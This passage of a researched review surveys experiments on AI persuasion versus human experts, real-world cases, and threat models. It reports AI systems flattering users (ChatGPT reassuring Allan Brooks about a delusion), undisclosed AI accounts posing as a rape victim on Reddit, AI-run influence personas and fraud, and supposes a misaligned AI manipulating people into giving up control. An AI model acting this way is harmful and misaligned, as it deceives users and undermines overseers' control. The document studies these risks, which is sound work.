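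These leads are too large to be luck. AI's lead over the canvassers, for example, was between 4.3 and 7.5 points after allowing for the margin of error. Dropout is a more serious concern. Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of persuadees in each experiment left before giving their final rating, and in the first two experiments more of them left when they had a human partner. If those who left were mostly people the humans had persuaded, the humans would look less persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues used *Lee bounds* to calculate how small the lead could be under the most unfavourable assumption about who left, and AI was still ahead.

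The researchers also checked whether the human persuaders got tired, since many held several conversations in a row, but their later conversations were as persuasive as their earlier ones. Persuadees sometimes waited longer for a human partner, but this did not explain the AI's lead either.

### How many opponents changed sides

Among people who opposed the AI's position before the conversation, 48 per cent supported it afterwards. This is a remarkable success rate for a 14-minute conversation about politics. But the most persuasive systems yet tested against experts still failed to win over about half of the people who disagreed with them, even though those people were paid to pay attention.

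The figure depends a lot on where the opponents started. Someone who moves by the average of 12.9 points crosses the middle of the scale only if she starts above about 37. A firm republican who rates the monarchy at 5 could move by 30 points, more than twice the average, and still count as a failure. Someone who starts at 48 and moves by 3 points counts as a convert, but she might have drifted that far without talking to anybody, so some of the 48 who crossed would probably have done so without the AI.

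Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all opponents start at 40 and half at 15, and that a chatbot raises each of them by 15 points. It converts the half who started at 40, a conversion rate of 50 per cent. If they had all started at 15, it would have converted none. A campaign can therefore use a conversion rate to estimate how many people it might win over on a particular issue, but the rate is a poor measure of how strongly a persuader can move someone with settled views.

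### Coaching the debaters

The debaters might have lost because they didn't know what worked on Prolific users. Their practice before the first experiment had given them no feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and review their past results. It also showed them what the AI would have written at important moments in a conversation.

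The coached debaters still lost. It was reasonable to expect them to learn from the AI, since chess and Go players have learned a good deal by studying the moves of stronger programs. One explanation is that the debaters understood what the AI was doing but couldn't do it themselves. A debater might know that a good reply contains eight relevant facts, but remember only three and need time to type them.

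### An AI held to human speed

To test this explanation, the second experiment included AI persuaders that had to write like the debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages had averaged 51 words and taken 92 seconds. The researchers delayed the AI's replies to match, which was easy. Controlling the length was harder, because some models kept writing more than they were told to and others kept writing less. So each day the researchers gave each model a new target, chosen to bring its overall average to 51 words by the end:

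next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations completed. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words after 40 per cent of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages that in the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51 words.

When both sides could write only about 50 words every minute and a half, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the two were about equally persuasive. This is probably the project's most informative result, because it suggests that AI's advantage came from writing more and faster rather than from techniques that champion debaters lack. But a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the tie is weak evidence that human experts could compete with AI in practice.

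### The claim-density explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins mainly because it delivers more information in the same conversation. Software extracted and counted the fact-checkable claims in every persuader's messages. An unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12.

Claim density was also closely correlated with persuasiveness across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two experiments. The logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, so going from 10 claims to 20 should help about as much as going from 20 to 40. The correlation was almost as strong among the humans alone and among the AI versions alone, so it can't just come from AI making more claims and being more persuasive for some other reason.

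The team then asked whether AI had any advantage left once the number of claims was taken into account. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the individual conversations:

attitude afterwards = a + b × log(number of claims) + c × (1 if the persuader is human, 0 if AI)

The full version also adjusts for factors such as the issue and the person's prior attitude. If AI had a persuasive advantage unrelated to the number of claims, *c* would be clearly negative. Without data from the slowed-down AI, the estimate was −0.9 points, with a margin of error from −3.0 to +1.1. With those data, it was +1.4, which would mean that humans were slightly more persuasive per claim. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

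The people being persuaded also rated their partners, which provided more evidence. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. This fits the explanation, though not perfectly, since a loss of information alone should not make people feel less understood.

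### Why the explanation is still uncertain

The researchers randomly assigned some AI persuaders to be slow and brief, so the limits on speed and length caused the loss of persuasiveness. But these limits changed several things at once. A shorter message has fewer claims and less room to explain them or to acknowledge what the other person said. Waiting a minute and a half for a reply may also annoy people. A cleaner test would keep message length and reply speed the same and randomly vary only the number of facts.

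The rest of the evidence is correlational. Persuaders who make more claims may also be better prepared, more fluent or more confident. The persuadee also affects the count. Someone who is curious and half convinced may keep asking questions, which prompts more claims, and she may also be the person most likely to change her mind. Few humans can type anything like 37 claims in 15 minutes, so comparing humans and AI "at the same number of claims" relies on a part of the equation's fitted curve with hardly any human data.

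Outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they can't count the claims themselves in most conversations because the team published only 24 examples. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not let researchers share the full transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

AI may also be more persuasive because people argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people had said there was little point in trying to change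 an AI's mind, because it can't hold a real opinion or because its position is fixed.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI, but people may have guessed when their partner instantly produced several paragraphs about pension policy. If they guessed and stopped arguing, that would have increased the AI's lead. People rated the slowed-down AI as 7.5 points more human and may have argued with it more as a result, which could explain part of the drop in persuasiveness that the team attributes to information. But the earlier conversations about conspiracy theories worked equally well when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the size of this effect probably depends on the subject.

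The two explanations are compatible, because a person who isn't trying to argue back may also be more easily impressed by a long list of facts. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who developed the elaboration likelihood model, found in 1984 that nine arguments persuaded people with little stake in an issue more than three did, even if the arguments were weak. Adding weak arguments did not help persuade people who expected the issue to affect them. If AI's claims persuade partly because their number suggests a good case, then 37 claims may persuade someone who has properly considered only a few.

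### True and false claims

The software that counted the claims also checked them by searching the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the people being persuaded could not tell them apart.

This agrees with the team's 2025 experiments. A false claim persuades as well as an equally good true one, and a dishonest persuader can make up as many as he likes. That may hardly matter on a question with plenty of real evidence on both sides, such as the state pension age. It would matter much more to someone defending a position with little evidence behind it, since the shortage of true claims would no longer limit him.

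The result is not surprising given how little time persuadees had to check claims. Checking 37 claims in 14 minutes would have left less than 25 seconds for each, including the time needed to read them and reply.

### Raising real money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to do something that cost them money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the conversations that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that led to the most action. The more people said they had learned from a type of conversation, the more their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). But how much they said they had learned did not predict what they did (a correlation of −0.16, which could easily be chance). Giving people information about the issue was one of the best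 strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour.

For the new experiment, the researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different instruction, which was to tell people what a donation achieves. This strategy had worked for political action. Claude competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm. The charity was Save the Children, which suited the canvassers well because AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

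After a conversation of about ten minutes, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude raised an extra 14.7 pence per person on average, and it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. (These results are from the version of November 2026. The first version, from June, gave somewhat different figures.)

Claim density can't be the whole explanation, because the kind of information mattered. Persuadees also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about. These included stirring people's emotions, helping them plan how to give, and moving them from small commitments to larger ones, although Claude's instructions mentioned only the effects of donations. Claude may have used these other methods without being told to, or people who liked a conversation may have given it high marks for everything.

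The donors gave real money, but it was part of a bonus they had only just received, and the most they could give was £1. People who donated through AppcoUK between 2016 and 2023 gave about £36 each of their own money. Nobody knows whether Claude's advantage would hold for donations that large, or for a decision such as how to vote.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees back, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after the typical conversation with a canvasser's group. The AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The humans' effects had also mostly faded.

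Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Those who had talked to Claude did not give detectably more than the control group.

The team registered its plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and some participants almost certainly did not reply. But the follow-up still makes its comparison with the control group, and the results fit reasonably well with the 2025 experiments, in which GPT-4o's effect shrank by more than half after a month.

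The conspiracy experiments are the main exception, with an effect that was still present after two months. The subject may explain the difference. A conspiracy believer who learns why a particular building collapsed has an answer to a specific question, and may never hear a good argument against it. Someone who changes her mind about immigration goes back to the same newspapers, friends and neighbours who helped form her old view. Lazarsfeld and Klapper described similar influences in the 1940s and 1950s.

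It matters less that the effect fades if a persuader needs only one decision. Save the Children kept the donations, even though the donors were no more generous months later. A persuader who wants a lasting belief would have to persuade the same person repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether further conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

### What the contest left out

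The people being persuaded were all paid volunteers who had agreed to hold a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the result but calls this "easy-mode persuasion". Felix Simon, who studies AI and the media at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This is a strong reason not to assume that chatbots will have the same effects in daily life, but a weaker objection to the comparison with humans, who were less persuasive with the same attentive audience.

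Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That seems less convincing, because people on Prolific sign up to earn about £12 an hour, and many of them presumably have firm opinions about immigration or assisted suicide.

The rules of the chat probably favoured the AI. To stop people from using chatbots to write their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, so a debater with a week's research in front of her had to retype every fact. Human persuaders also could not start typing until their partner had replied. In an ordinary online chat, a debater could paste in prepared paragraphs, which could close some of the gap with the AI if the number of claims matters as much as the team thinks.

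By the same reasoning, if AI wins text conversations mainly by supplying more information, its lead should shrink when both sides speak. A debater who writes 51 words in 92 seconds produces about 33 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150. An AI can write far faster than a person, but it can't usefully talk much faster, because the listener has to follow. Its lead might not disappear, since the AI would still have more facts available.

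There is little direct evidence on this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and another experiment in which careful, non-judgmental listening during video calls did not make people more persuasive. These results make it less likely that a human face or a sympathetic manner would easily make up the difference. But neither experiment compared a human speaker with an AI, and neither took place face to face, which is how fundraisers and trial lawyers do most of their work.

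The human side also included no politicians, and its only salespeople were the charity canvassers. So AI has met the standard for superhuman persuasion against the people it faced, in typed conversation, but nobody has tested it against the best persuaders in the settings they would choose.

Finally, every persuader was a stranger. Outside experiments, people often take advice from a doctor, a sister or a colleague they have trusted for years, and AI's lead over strangers may not extend to them. A chatbot that someone talks to every day might gain the same kind of trust. It might also lose that trust, as Claude did to some extent in the quiz experiment.

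## What AI persuasion has done outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, a persuader has to get people's attention first, and sceptics think AI loses most of its advantage at this step. Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit AI systems for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. He looked for them in elections and on social media and found almost nothing.

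Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*. Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This placement is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

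### Where the figure of 73 in 8,000 comes from

Science's *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, a news feature from August 2026, includes a result that sceptics of AI persuasion can cite. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature, Yale researchers used Facebook advertisements to offer people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. About 8,000 people saw the offer, but only 73 had a conversation of at least two turns.

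The number comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the project that found Claude about as persuasive as campaign videos. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two.

Most of the 8,253 probably scrolled past the offer without reading it, as people do with most advertisements, so the result does not mean that 99 per cent of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI. A click rate of about one per cent is normal online. It shows how hard it is to start a conversation with a stranger through an advertisement, but it is little evidence about people who already have a chatbot open. However, a university ran this advertisement, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people would respond even less to other advertisers.

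### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues also estimated whether chatbots would save a campaign money. The calculation is a simple division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who change their minds

In their first experiment, Claude and a three-minute video both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. About five weeks later, roughly 5 percentage points of the effect remained. The researchers assumed that chatbots would have this effect on everyone who started a conversation, but that only a hundredth of an advertisement's effect would remain outside an experiment, because people can ignore YouTube advertisements.

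| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Facebook advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Facebook advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey website Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the chatbot accounts for only about 5 cents of each conversation. Nearly all the rest goes on finding someone to talk to it.

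The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the 1 per cent used in the calculation was the lowest answer anyone gave. Using the median, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbots' effect also shrank to 14 per cent, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

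The discount should probably be smaller for chatbots than for advertisements, since someone who types a reply is at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that the people they recruited on Facebook were less willing to engage than those on Prolific, so assuming no loss would overstate the chatbots' effect. Newer chatbots are more persuasive than the ones in these experiments, which would lower the cost. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed her mind about college fees, and she may still vote for the same candidate.

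Chatbots are also hard to use this way on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users. If all of them took part, the chatbots would persuade an estimated 5,500 voters. Showing the paid Facebook advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national American elections after AI had beaten human experts at persuasion. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. Republicans lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

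This argument can rule out only a very large effect. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and an AI advertising campaign that gained Republicans half a point would have produced almost the same result. Like other advertisements, those made with AI also cannot answer a viewer's objections.

AI-written text messages are a closer match to the experiments. A human usually writes the first message, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts that led to over 35,000 conversations, or just over one per hundred texts. One of its partners gave higher figures in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), saying that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. Both accounts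 could be true if the firm texted each voter several times. Tadepalli cites a campaign that got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted.

These figures show how many people replied, but not whether anyone changed their mind. A campaign could find out by running a field experiment like those from before 2018. The midterms are good evidence that few people talk to campaign chatbots, but without a published experiment of this kind, they are poor evidence of how the chatbots affect those who do.

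### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the attention problem by using the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards its author a "delta".

According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. Some replies used personal details, such as age and political leaning, that another model had guessed from the poster's earlier comments. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports success rates three to six times the human baseline. These rates are higher than one in 13 because the researchers left out some comments, such as those on posts that users later deleted.

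The forum's users did not know that they were part of an experiment or talking to AI, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Linch recounts that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in 2025, the moderators complained publicly, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

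Linch considers the experiment more realistic because of the lies, since a malicious persuader would lie too. That is a fair point, but the lies also mean that the result can't be credited to good arguments alone. A poster may reasonably change his mind after reading a crime victim's account, without knowing that the account is false.

The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and many human comments are short or careless. A poster can also award a delta after accepting only a small exception to his view, and everyone who posts on the forum claims to be open to changing their mind. Still, this is the best evidence that AI can persuade people who are following their own interests rather than earning a participation fee. It suggests that a persuader can partly get around the attention bottleneck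 by finding arguments already under way.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies have secretly used AI to try to influence public opinion for several years, but they have mostly reached few people. OpenAI's first report on these efforts, in May 2024, described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models. OpenAI rated their reach on the *Breakout Scale*, which runs from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a government response or violence. Tadepalli points out that none of the five scored above 2. Some got so few replies that they used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

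Later cases were similar but larger. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on the social network X that belonged to a Russian operation using AI-assisted fake personas. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

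AI helps these operations produce more. Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University studied a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published many more articles a day on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Low reach is a good reason to doubt that these operations changed many minds. But companies can report only the operations they catch, and those that attract little attention from real people may be the easiest to recognise as fake. An operator can also run an openly available model on his own computers, where no AI company can see this use. We therefore learn more from the published cases about clumsy operations than about the best ones.

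### Fraud

Fraudsters need the attention of far fewer people than politicians do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster holds 10,000 chatbot conversations at 5 cents each and one person hands over $10,000. He has spent $500 and made a profit of $9,500, although he failed to persuade the other 9,999 people.

The best-known AI fraud cost the engineering company Arup about $25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, and at first suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers. Once he believed he was talking to his boss, an instruction was enough, so the fraudsters did not need to argue unusually well.

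Experiments suggest that AI can write the messages too. In a 2024 study by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails that AI had written without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary spam got 12 per cent. Another team compared humans and AI in a small, week-long imitation of a romance scam, in which the fraudster befriends the victim before asking for anything. At the end, 46 per cent of the people who had chatted with the AI agreed to install a harmless app, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. This suggests that AI can build trust over several days, though installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings.

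Nobody has a good estimate of how much more money fraudsters have taken because of AI. Victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the messages, and losses to online fraud were rising before language models became common. People also use chatbots to identify scams, and OpenAI estimated in 2025 that they used ChatGPT for this up to three times as often as fraudsters used it to carry scams out.

### Persuasion in everyday conversations

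A chatbot may also influence people when nobody has asked it to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often ordinary advice from chatbots contains persuasive techniques. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered the questions in 6,000 simulated conversations. Another model played the user, who might vent, argue or ask for facts. For comparison, the researchers told the answering model to be persuasive in some of the conversations.

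Software searched the replies for 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in 99.96 per cent of 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 per cent of the AI replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. People relied more than the AI on negative emotions and personal experience, and only people made threats.

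The figure of 99.96 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because a chatbot makes a logical appeal whenever it gives a reason for its advice, and most people prefer advice that comes with reasons. Chatbots also tend to write longer replies, which are more likely to contain at least one technique. The users were simulated, so the audit could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

In conversations about mental health, 53.1 per cent of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6 per cent overall. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much affirmation could confirm a harmful belief or make people dependent on the chatbot. Qwen3, a Chinese model, offered more affirmation and appeals to positive emotions, while Claude relied more on logic and evidence. The way companies train their models therefore probably affects how much the models support a user's mistaken ideas.

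### Delusions and dependence

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. The conversation began with a question about pi, and he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to security agencies to warn them. According to *The New York Times*, which obtained the whole conversation, he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after Google's Gemini told him that the discovery was almost certainly not real.

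This is a far bigger change of belief than any experiment on AI persuasion has produced, and Brooks acted on it. The belief grew as ChatGPT agreed with his guesses and elaborated on them, and he responded with bolder ones, but nobody had chosen it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it made the model too sycophantic.

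There are reports of other people having similar experiences, some of which ended in hospitalization or death. It is hard to establish how often chatbots caused these experiences, and each kind of evidence has a different weakness.

**Company data** cover the most people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. However, schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3 per cent of people, so many users would show signs of psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and reported in January 2026 that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.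 The researchers could not see what users believed before or after the conversations.

**Clinical reports** give much more detail about each person. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had seen 12 patients that year whose psychosis was connected with chatbot use. Psychiatrists at the same university published the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking a stimulant and had barely slept, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital, then relapsed some months later after another period of poor sleep and heavy chatbot use. The timing makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but doctors can't separate its effect from that of lost sleep. Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom,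 since a person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night.

**Lawsuits** can bring out full transcripts and internal company documents that researchers rarely see. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Brooks also sued the company, in November. Transcripts can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies, but not what the person would have done without those replies. Because lawyers choose the most serious cases, lawsuits can't show how common such harm is.

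Random assignment would help, but no researcher could ethically try to make people delusional. The closest large experiment, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants decided how long to use it, and lonely people may have used it more.

The evidence makes it likely that chatbots have deepened some people's delusions, but it is less certain that they cause many new ones in people who were not already at risk. The cases also show that chatbots can sometimes get a person's attention easily, as with Brooks, who spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT without being paid to.

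### Assistants that already have people's attention

Tadepalli's campaigns had to interrupt people, but hundreds of millions of people start conversations with an assistant every week. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study that found more than a quarter of American adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Whoever controls a popular assistant would not need to buy advertisements to reach its users.

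Fewer people ask about politics. In October 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 8 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, though another survey, using a different question, found 40 per cent. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic news article *دراسة أميركية* describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. In the weeks before the midterms, 36 per cent of them asked for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent.

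Researchers at Princeton got a very different result when they put questions to ChatGPT through 160 people's own accounts in the last days of the campaign. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Much of the difference is probably because the Princeton team sent fixed questions, while the Yale participants could explain their views over several turns. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned very slightly towards the user's own party. That would strengthen existing opinions rather than change them, much as Klapper described for the mass media in 1960.

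The Princeton team repeated the test about a week after the election and found that ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). The share of its answers to such questions that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78 per cent before the election to zero afterwards. OpenAI had probably been using special settings for the election. If so, a company can quickly change what its assistant tells voters.

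Outsiders can also influence chatbots' answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise the office he was running for. He got profiles for himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots would have information to use. This was helpful, but a less honest candidate could plant false information in the same way.

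An assistant that people use every week could also, in principle, influence them through many small nudges. How far these add up depends on how quickly each one fades:

largest total effect = effect of one nudge / (1 − share that remains until the next)

About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, which is roughly 80 per cent a week if the effect fades at a constant rate. If an assistant shifted someone's opinion by half a point each week and the effect faded at that rate, the total shift would level off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.8), or 2.5 points, however long the person kept using the assistant. If 95 per cent remained each week, it would level off at 10 points.

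Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this idea on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while others used an ordinary chatbot. Some of the people with the ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the effect was 1 percentage point for the secret persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

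Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into a persuasive conversation. This is the best answer so far to the worry about default assistants, and it supports Simon and Tadepalli. But the chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, and few people often discuss a particular economic policy. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about subjects on which people regularly ask for advice.

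A nudge may work much better when someone is about to make a choice. Huxiu mentions an experiment from the *Science* feature in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68 per cent of people chose it. Most of them probably cared little which book they got, whereas voters usually care which Senate candidate wins. But some voters know very little about the candidates for a transport board, so a nudge might influence them as it did the people choosing a book.

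## What a malicious actor or a misaligned AI could do with persuasion

Researchers who worry about AI persuasion mostly fear larger harms than a nudge towards a book or a transport board candidate. For example, a government could use it to control what its citizens believe, or an AI could get people to give up control over it. To judge these fears, we need a *threat model*, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what they would need. The best-known threat models for AI persuasion were written before the large experiments, so we can now check some of their assumptions against the results.

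### From social manipulation to superhuman persuasion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted.

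Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it far exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a social manipulation superpower could out-persuade every government, church and advertising agency put together, which is far more than beating champion debaters in typed conversation.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't control their lives. The objection applies well to persuasion, because a cleverer speaker gains influence only if listeners respond to the extra cleverness.

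In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI forecast *AI 2027*, considered more ordinary persuasion tools, such as chatbots, news feeds that select what people read, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, and did not think AI propaganda would drive the world insane. But he feared that even a modest loss in people's ability to reason together would matter, because those people would have to notice and solve the problems of advanced AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that working on this problem was more important than working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

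Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, tried to define how persuasive an AI would have to be. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she described three systems, each of which would have to succeed with about half of the people who used it:

| System | What it achieves | Chance of arriving early enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
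| Companion | After some months, it affects people's opinions as much as a charismatic partner would, and its owner chooses the opinions | 30% |
| Assistant | People rely on it more than on friends for questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

"Early enough" means at least a year before AI can plan over long periods, since a misaligned AI that could plan that way would have many other ways to gain power. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The three definitions are more useful because they are about trust rather than any particular belief. A persuader whose effects fade within days can still keep control of someone's opinions if the person comes back before the effects fade.

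Barnes thought that persuasion was limited by a shortage of personal time. Leaflets and advertisements have small effects, while a husband or wife probably has a large one. A campaign can't give every voter that much personal attention, but a company can give every user a chatbot. Barnes also calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, which developers could use as training data. Hackenburg and colleagues later trained their reward model on about 56,000 conversations, so a developer with that budget could collect over 500 times as many.

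She thought persuasion, as a separate problem, was about a tenth as dangerous as standard misalignment. But the two overlap, and she guessed that a quarter of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI would involve society-wide persuasion.

*Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, dropped the assumption that persuasion must be intentional. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not designed it to convince him of anything. Fogg's definition from the 1990s required intent, so it would have excluded this case.

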